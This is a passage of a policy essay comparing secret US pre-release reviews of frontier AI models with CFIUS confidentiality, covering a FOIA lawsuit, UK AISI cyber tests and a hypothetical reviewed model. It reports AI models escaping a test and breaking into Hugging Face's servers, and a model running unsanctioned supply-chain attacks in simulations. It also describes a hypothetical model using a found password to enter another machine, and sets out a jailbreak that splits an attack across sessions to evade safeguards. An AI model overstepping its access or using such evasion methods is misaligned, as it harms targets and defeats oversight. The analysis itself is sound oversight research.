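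### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to hold back its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports the request and says the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source was a person familiar with the matter.

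OpenAI confirmed the request the next day, June 26, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It added that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default," because such a process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

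OpenAI published its own assessment that the model did not reach the highest cyber risk level in the company's safety framework. Officials published no assessment, so outsiders could not compare OpenAI's conclusion with the government's. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said on July 7 that the government had approved a broad launch. Late that night, OpenAI announced that it would release the model on July 9. The restriction had lasted thirteen days.

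It was also unclear who had picked the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean that it only sent a list, but Axios called them "government-approved." A security company left out of the preview would need to know who chose the partners to decide whether to complain to OpenAI or the White House.

### The framework that officials finished and kept

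On August 3, an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework was complete, but would not describe it. Protect Democracy quotes the official as explaining that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The next day, the administration went through the framework with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

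The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. One term leaked. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the executives that the framework exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but that they might extend it to cover these models.

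The secrecy affects small developers more than large ones. Anthropic had worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the order, so it knew a good deal about the framework before officials finished it. A company of forty people might discover that its new model is very good at finding software flaws. It can ask the government whether the model is covered, a kind of question that CFIUS declines to answer. But it can't read the framework first, so it doesn't know what asking might commit it to.

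The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the two White House offices, Treasury and the Commerce bureau that handles export controls. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) listed the complete text of the framework first. The group also asked who was taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority. It asked the same questions about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the administration set up under the same order. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

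Protect Democracy asked the agencies to expedite its records requests, and none agreed. The National Cyber Director's office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search the records. The science office told the group to submit its request another way. Treasury and the Commerce bureau had not answered by the ten-day deadline for ruling on requests to expedite.

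The group sued in the federal district court in Washington on September 1. According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, it also asked for a preliminary injunction, with supporting declarations from several people, including state senator Josh Becker of California. In its complaint it gave three reasons for urgency:

- Congress would soon have to decide whether to extend the legal protections that GOLD EAGLE relies on, which were due to expire on September 30.
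- Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so each release may go through the review before anyone outside has seen the rules.
- In July, OpenAI models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident within about six weeks, and outside evaluators published their own, but no one could tell whether the government's review tests for such behavior.

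The two sides reached an agreement in September. In a joint report to the court on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE that AI companies had received, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs.

The government answered on October 30 that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. Protect Democracy posted the letter and the index of withheld records, and Bot Mutiny, a small online outlet, summarized both in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. The table is based on Bot Mutiny's summary.

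| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (another statute), 5 (privileged internal communications) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI developers which trusted partners may have early access, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

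Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, and in August a White House official referred to the framework as unclassified, which weakens the government's case for withholding it. Officials may have classified it later, or the White House official may have been imprecise. It may also be only partly classified, but then the government would have to explain why it can't release the rest.

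The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government. As with Treasury's reading of Section 721(c), officials are using a law about company submissions to withhold a text the government wrote. They would have to show that the seven pages contain such information, and even then the protection might not cover every page.

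Exemption 5 protects, among other things, deliberations before a decision. This protection usually doesn't cover rules an agency has adopted and is applying, and the White House had called the framework complete. But Forlini described the text that executives saw on August 4 as the current draft, which helps the government's case a little. If the July 31 text was only a draft, Protect Democracy could ask where the final version is, since the index lists no other version. The government also claims a separate privilege for presidential communications, which doesn't depend on whether the text was final.

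The draft order from May is the only record the government identified on legal authority. It reportedly includes a discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch. Such advice is normally privileged, so the claim of privilege is fairly strong. Oddly, the search found nothing on the subject written after the President signed the order.

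The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the emails. It says the names of the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. A developer wouldn't want rivals to see which banks or utilities are its customers, and an attacker might want to know who holds an unusually powerful hacking tool. Even so, officials could disclose how many partners there are, or what kinds of organizations qualify, without naming any.

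The first email in the index is from June 25, the day before OpenAI's preview began, and officials were still sending such messages in mid-September. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the emails describe partners "cleared" for access, which suggests that the government was approving names from the companies' lists and not just receiving them. The index lists no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the exemptions.

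### How the AI review compares with CFIUS

| | CFIUS | Review of frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | Section 721 | None named for the framework; export control law for the June 12 letter |
| Published procedure | Statute and detailed regulations | An outline in the executive order |
| Public criteria | Security factors in the law, guidance and examples | Cyber capability, measured by classified benchmarks |
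| Deadlines | 45 days for a review, 45 for an investigation, 15 for the President | Up to 30 days of access; no public deadline for a decision |
| Reports | Notices to Congress on finished cases and a public annual report | None required by the order |
| Final decisions | The President must announce each one | No duty to announce any |
| Access to court | Limited, but companies can challenge the procedure | The order creates no enforceable rights |

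The AI review discloses less than CFIUS on every point, and the difference is largest in procedure. When Brandsma's lawyers advise it to file with CFIUS, they can read which documents the Committee will want, when the review period starts and what happens if it expires. For the AI review, a developer that was not at the August meeting has only two paragraphs of an executive order to consult.

A company that cooperates with CFIUS can earn a safe harbor. Anthropic worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the government still forced the model offline three days after release. The framework may now protect developers who cooperate from having a model forced offline, but only people who have read it can tell whether it does.

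Congress also gets less information about the AI reviews than about CFIUS cases. It hears about finished CFIUS cases, but Protect Democracy wrote in September that Congress had not seen the AI framework. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that several senators had to write to the administration for basic information.

Access to court is harder to compare, because nobody has tested it for AI models. The order's clause on enforceable rights is standard wording and doesn't take away constitutional rights. Anthropic got a letter without details and had to act at once. Foreign buyers gained the right to see unclassified evidence in *Ralls*. A judge might extend that right to a developer in Anthropic's position, or might decide that a temporary export restriction is too different from the forced sale of a company. OpenAI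 had even less to challenge, because it had agreed to a request.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI review, which is only a few months old and couldn't have produced an annual report yet. CFIUS also began with only an executive order. But in its early years the Committee rarely considered a deal, while the AI review affected two of the world's leading developers within its first month.

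CFIUS and the US review of frontier AI models are about equally closed about the reasons for their decisions. The government hasn't published why it lifted its restrictions on GPT-5.6, and in both systems the public depends on what companies choose to reveal. AI developers probably reveal more than companies under CFIUS review, because they can't withdraw a product from millions of users, or launch one to only a handful, without explaining why.

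### Licensing or voluntary cooperation

Critics think the government has created a licensing system and kept its rules secret. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export controls on Anthropic were a warning to every other developer, and that OpenAI had that warning in mind when it accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later. It also worries that officials could show favoritism without anyone finding out, for example by giving one political party's organization early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other's. The think tank has no evidence that this has happened, and it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Adam Conner wrote both its article and the October list of open questions, so the two shouldn't count as independent views.

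The administration says that developers participate voluntarily, that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and that the partners' names are the companies' confidential business information. The order supports the first point, at least on paper. The other two are reasons to protect particular facts, such as a threshold that hostile developers could aim to stay under or the name of a power company testing Mythos. They are much weaker reasons to hide how long a review lasts or whether a company can appeal.

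The companies whose secrets the government says it is protecting have asked for more openness about the review process. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." OpenAI wants the process to be repeatable. Neither company has called for publishing customer lists, and both would presumably object to doing so.

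The timing supports the critics, since OpenAI agreed to a limit while its main rival's best models were offline by government order. But OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution with a model it considered a large step up in capability, and it had planned some restrictions itself. To show that the program is voluntary, the administration would need to publish the part of the framework on what happens to a developer that declines.

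## What an AI overseer would gain and lose by copying CFIUS secrecy

Congress may replace the present review, and other governments may set up their own. Either step would create an AI overseer, a government body that reviews frontier AI models or developers and can influence or block a release. Its designers could borrow the CFIUS rules by keeping everything a company submits confidential, treating the outcome of the review and the reasons for it as part of the submission, and publishing yearly totals.

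A hypothetical case helps to test those rules. Larkfield, an American developer, brings a new model called Wren to an overseer before release. Wren is good at finding software flaws, and Larkfield has trained it to refuse to help with attacks. The overseer's evaluators discover that Wren will help with an attack if they split it into small tasks and give each one to a separate session, so that no single request looks harmful. The overseer holds the release for four weeks, until Larkfield adds a monitor that links sessions from the same customer.

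### Early contact and candid reports

Treasury's main argument for CFIUS secrecy is that publicity would keep companies from filing. The argument is weaker for AI models that a company wants to sell. A small fund can buy a stake in Tarrow without attracting attention, but an overseer has only a few developers to watch, and Larkfield can't offer Wren to millions of people unnoticed. If the law requires a review, the overseer will notice on launch day that a developer skipped it.

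Secrecy still helps before the launch. Larkfield might want to show officials Wren in January, when the model is half-trained and its safeguards are still easy to change. It probably won't if a rival could learn what Wren can do and when it will come out. CFIUS protects draft filings for a similar reason, and an AI overseer should too. Most of the need for this secrecy ends at launch, when rivals can try Wren.

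The need for candor is a better reason for secrecy when something goes wrong inside a company. Suppose an unreleased version of Wren finds a password during a test and uses it to enter another of Larkfield's computers. Nobody outside the company notices, so the overseer will hear about it only if Larkfield reports it. If the overseer published every report immediately, Larkfield's lawyers might advise that the episode didn't quite meet the definition of an incident and so didn't have to be reported.

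OpenAI published a long report after its models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, but Hugging Face could have gone public even if OpenAI had not. In a September letter to the Senate, posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition complained that AI companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The complaint shows both why the public wants disclosure and why an overseer might have to promise confidentiality to hear about these incidents at all.

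### Model security and dangerous details

Larkfield's submission might describe its training methods, its safeguards and where it stores Wren's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model itself, whereas a thief with Tarrow's drawings would still have to build the pump controllers. The case for protecting submissions is therefore at least as strong for AI as for foreign investment.

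Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need to assess a risk, protect it with adequate security measures, and delete it once they no longer need it. Section 721(c) has no such limits. An overseer that copied it could build up a store of secrets that foreign intelligence services would want to steal, which is a reason to collect less.

The overseer should never publish attack code that Wren wrote. It is less clear whether the overseer should describe how the evaluators got around the safeguards. Once Larkfield installs its monitor, the method no longer works on Wren, but it may still work on other companies' models.

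Dangerous abilities tend to appear in several models at about the same time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the gains were not limited to one model family. AISI's explanation, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, is that these skills increasingly come as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Models can also share weaknesses in their safeguards, as Anthropic's June tests of Fable and rival models suggested.

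This overlap makes secrecy both more useful and more harmful than it is for CFIUS. If the overseer published the split-session method, attackers could try it on every model that hadn't been fixed. If it told only Larkfield, other developers would keep selling models with a flaw they didn't know about. CFIUS rarely has this problem. The danger in the sale of Tarrow, for example, mostly concerns Tarrow, Brandsma and the Navy.

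When software researchers find a flaw, they have long warned the affected companies privately, given them time to repair it, and published afterwards. Under a law modeled on Section 721(c), and read as broadly as Treasury reads it, the evaluators' discovery would count as derived from Larkfield's submission, so the overseer would need Larkfield's consent to warn its rivals. Larkfield might prefer to let them find the flaw themselves. An AI law would therefore need an exception, which CFIUS has never had, for safety warnings to other developers.

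Even with that exception, the overseer might have to keep some methods secret for years. People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the old version, so its developer can't repair every copy.

### What the UK AI Security Institute published

AISI has shown how much a government body can publish about dangerous capabilities. On December 1, 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no deliberately planted weakness. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), came out the same day.

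AISI published its test results for GPT-6.2 Astra quickly by the standards of CFIUS, whose annual report figures can take nineteen months to appear. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI tested a pre-release version of the model from November 10 to 13. OpenAI published its own safety assessment on November 17, and AISI's results followed two weeks later.

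AISI named the models and gave their success rates, running times and costs. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) also reports the models' starting position, their exact goal, and the fields their research drew on, such as cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. The network belonged to a fictional company, so AISI could describe its defenses without exposing anyone's real ones. An overseer that found a way into the software of an actual water utility would have to withhold much more.

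People with no connection to OpenAI could use the results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments, and a bank's security staff could take that advice even if the bank had never bought anything from OpenAI. While a CFIUS decision about Tarrow would mostly interest other suppliers and buyers, a finding about a frontier model concerns its users and anyone they might attack.

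The report is also some evidence against the claim that publication scares developers away. On September 28, AISI published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Six weeks later, AISI was testing an unreleased OpenAI model with its cyber safeguards switched off, which it could hardly have done without OpenAI's help. This is only one company, though, and OpenAI may have expected the December results to do it little harm. It had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber rating, "Critical," and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI's results supported that rating.

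AISI also had an easier task than an overseer would have. It measured what the models could do without safeguards, and it doesn't decide whether a company may release them. OpenAI replied that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who want broader access to its cyber skills. An overseer would have to explain why those measures were or weren't enough, and attackers would learn more from that explanation than from a success rate. AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on the same network, so a careless reader might conclude that only OpenAI's are dangerous.

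### Secret criteria and dependence on insiders

AISI admitted several weaknesses in its test. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A router error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Readers can therefore discount the result a little. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately next time.

The US tests for covered frontier models are classified. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers therefore may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the criteria do not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. A similar router error in the National Security Agency's test network could delay a model without the developer ever learning of the error. The government's own experts might catch it, but fewer people would be checking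 their work.

Keeping tests secret is useful because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to answer them badly. This justifies hiding the questions, but not the level of danger they are meant to detect. OpenAI publishes such a level in its framework, where a model can reach "Critical" by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that it couldn't rule out that level. Outsiders can debate whether the definition is too lax without seeing any test questions.

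Unpublished rules would also hurt new entrants more under an AI overseer than they do under CFIUS. A lawyer who has taken six Navy suppliers through a CFIUS review can use that experience to advise a seventh. In frontier AI, most of the experience belongs to a few developers that compete with the newcomer and have no reason to share it. A newcomer could hire their former employees or retired officials, but they would be scarce and expensive.

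Early access makes the problem worse. Ropes & Gray expects the choice of trusted partners to affect competition, since it may create a tier of companies that get the strongest models first. A security firm that is left out and doesn't know the standard can't tell whether it fell short or lacked White House connections. The Center for American Progress similarly worries that a President could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor his family had invested in go ahead. CFIUS-style secrecy would make such favoritism hard to detect, and publishing yearly totals wouldn't help much.

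### Too few developers for anonymous totals

CFIUS can hide most companies in its totals because it handles about 270 deals a year. An AI overseer would have far fewer cases. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). AISI says in its trends report that it studied just over 30 frontier systems in two years.

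Suppose an overseer reviews nine models in a year and publishes the following table. All the numbers are invented, and "cleared" means cleared without delay.

| Type of model | Submitted | Cleared | Delayed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, run only by its developer | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| General-purpose, open-weight | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Specialized in biology | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All models | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

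The table contains no names, but anyone who follows the industry will probably know which company was preparing an open-weight model and which makes a biology model. The developers can work out even more. If two companies submitted the seven models in the top row and one of them had a single model delayed, that company knows the other delay was its rival's.

The overseer could try hiding every number below five. That would leave four numbers, the 7 and 5 in the top row and the 9 and 5 in the bottom row. But because the top row accounts for all five clearances, a reader could still work out that neither the open-weight model nor the biology model was cleared. To prevent that, the overseer would have to drop the rows and publish only that it received nine models and cleared five, which wouldn't show what was wrong with the other four.

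Adding the names would not make the totals a good test for favoritism either. Suppose one company submitted four of the seven models in the top row, the other submitted three, and both delays fell on the first company. Officials who chose two models at random would produce that result 29 percent of the time, because six of the 21 possible pairs come entirely from the first company. With so few cases, a reader has to know why each model was delayed to judge whether officials favored a company.

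Pooling five years of decisions would still give only about 45 cases, and many of the models would be obsolete by the time the figures came out. Anonymous totals are most of what CFIUS publishes, but they would probably be the least useful part of its system for an AI overseer to copy.

Keeping the outcome secret often wouldn't work. On the day GPT-5.6 went to a limited group, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media that the company had changed its planned open launch at the government's request. Anthropic's customers noticed within hours that Fable was gone. Once a company has announced a model or people are using it, secrecy about the outcome mostly hides the reason. Secrecy protects more if nobody outside the company knows the model exists.

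### What current laws and bills provide

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws require a lot of information to be published, but nearly all of it comes from the developers.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Brookings adds that developers must publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The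 law exempts these summaries, the incident reports and whistleblowers' reports from California's Public Records Act.

SB 53 offers developers confidentiality for the material they would be most reluctant to hand over, and it makes the duty to report enforceable. ZwillGen puts the maximum penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation. A federal overseer could also combine confidentiality with mandatory reporting.

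According to the text on Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish a yearly report, starting January 1, 2027, with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the legislature as the recipient. The office must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

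The small-numbers problem affects this report too, but probably less than it would affect release decisions. If the office described models that escaped a test and broke into another company's servers, readers would think of OpenAI, but that incident is already public. If it described an unreleased model that used a password it had found, as in Larkfield's case, readers would have no launch date to match to the description, and the developer could be any of several companies. The report needs these descriptions to be useful, because other developers couldn't learn how to prevent the next incident from a bare count of two or three.

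New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from Wiley. As in California, developers must publish transparency reports before deploying new frontier models. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Polk notes that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services. An encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, gives the deadline as 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger, and says that a new office in the department will publish annual reports.

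Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. It protects trade secrets and source code in particular, along with inspections, legal proceedings, and public and national security. Like Section 721(c), it mainly covers information that others hand over, and it doesn't require an authority to keep its own reasoning secret. The Act also requires the European Commission to publish a list of the general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk. The US government has published no such list of covered frontier models.

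The state laws say little about explaining government decisions, because state officials don't approve releases under them. Three proposals in Congress would change that. In Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but they work differently:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organizations to check models. The original version, from July, included model cards, audits and incident reports.
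- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, also relies on independent organizations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet standards set by the government. Its sponsors announced an outline in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) and followed it with a discussion draft.

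Hashim and colleagues compare the regulators' powers but don't discuss what the regulators would have to publish about their decisions. Those publication requirements deserve as much attention from Congress as the powers. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as in effect putting the Trump administration's current approach into law, and that approach has so far included secret rules. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts, whichever law the government uses.

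The SAFE AI Act shows why Congress couldn't just copy the wording of Section 721(c), which protects information that companies file. An evaluator stationed at Larkfield would learn much that the company never filed. The law would have to say whether her observations belong to Larkfield and whether the regulator may describe them. The draft act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Larkfield might then worry more about lawsuits than press coverage, in which case confidentiality alone wouldn't make it candid. Congress could bar plaintiffs from using an incident report in court but let them prove the same facts in other ways.

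### One release decision in four layers

An overseer can publish different things about Wren at different times. Suppose Larkfield submits the model on March 2, and the overseer pauses the release on March 16 and clears Wren on April 13.

**Public criteria.** The overseer publishes its rules months before Larkfield submits anything. It will review any model that can carry out a complete attack on a well-defended network without human help. It will clear the model if expert evaluators, working for 200 hours with the safeguards on, can't get help with such an attack from it. The test networks and the evaluators' methods stay secret. Larkfield can run its own trial in February and might find the split-session problem before the government does.

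Officials would have to spend time writing and repeatedly revising the rules. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and the models beat it the first time. The most serious objection is that developers would aim only to meet the criteria. A model whose safeguards fail after 210 hours would pass, and a company under commercial pressure may stop improving them once it expects to pass. The overseer could keep the power to hold back a model that meets the criteria, as long as it explained each exception. Developers would then have slightly less certainty, though far more than they have now.

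With prompt notice of the outcome, the overseer announces on March 17 that it has put Wren on hold because of a concern about cyber misuse. On April 14 it announces that it has cleared the model with one condition, which concerns monitoring. Customers can plan around the delay, and rivals can see whether officials treat Larkfield like everyone else. Larkfield may lose some sales, and its investors may worry more than they need to.

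Attackers would also learn from a notice of a hold that Wren has a weakness worth looking for. If trusted partners already have access, a criminal might try to steal one of their accounts during those four weeks. And if Larkfield hasn't announced Wren, its competitors would learn from the notice that the model exists. The overseer could wait to announce a hold until the developer has announced the model or released it to anyone outside the company. But Larkfield could then withdraw Wren without the public ever hearing of it, much as companies now abandon deals before a President can block them. The overseer could at least record such withdrawals for the people who see the full file.

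**A statement of reasons after a delay.** As soon as the evaluators confirm the problem, the overseer privately warns other developers. In July it publishes a page explaining that Wren's safeguards had judged each session separately, so a customer could hide an attack by splitting it across sessions. The overseer also reports that Larkfield now links each customer's sessions, and that after that change the evaluators failed to get through in the time allowed. It says it rejected Larkfield's first offer, a broader ban on security questions, because the ban would have blocked defenders' ordinary work without stopping the attack. It leaves out the prompts, the software the evaluators attacked and the signals the monitor uses.

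A small developer would find this part most useful, because it could test its own model for the same flaw and would know that making the model refuse more questions wasn't an acceptable fix. Removing Larkfield's name would achieve little, because everyone knows whose release was delayed in March. The overseer would have to pay technical staff to write the page, and Larkfield would want time to object to it.

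Publishing the page might help attackers more than developers. Even without the prompts, "divide the attack among sessions" is a good hint, and some developers may not have fixed their models by July. But a long delay would make the advice less useful, because developers release new models every few weeks or months. It would be better to tie publication to the repair. The overseer could publish once the developers it warned have tested their models, or after perhaps six months at the latest, so that one slow company can't keep the page secret forever. Some findings, such as a way to get instructions for making a pathogen, should never be published in this form. For those, the overseer could publish only the kind of risk and that it had warned the other developers.

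**Congress and an independent reviewer get a full file.** It contains the test records, the letters between Larkfield and the overseer, the list of trusted partners and any contact with the White House about Wren. The reviewer compares it with the file on a rival's model. If that model had the same flaw and got clearance in two days, she asks why. She also decides whether the overseer's cuts to the public statement were necessary, because officials shouldn't decide that alone when the text might embarrass them. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Those auditors can't do the reviewer's job, because they examine the developer and not the government's treatment of it.

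Reviewers with enough technical skill would be hard to find, and many would have worked for one of the developers. Every extra reader also makes a leak more likely, and a leaked file on how to defeat a model's safeguards could do more damage than a leaked CFIUS notice. The overseer could reduce this risk by keeping model weights out of the case file and letting people read the most sensitive parts only in a secure room.

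A harder complaint to answer is that the public would still have to take someone's word for it. Members of Congress may not read the file, or may go easy on a President of their own party. The reviewer could publish a short finding each time on whether the overseer had followed its criteria, which readers could compare with the public statement of reasons. Without the other three layers, readers would have nothing to compare the finding with, and would know about as much as the public now knows about the Committee's briefings to Congress.
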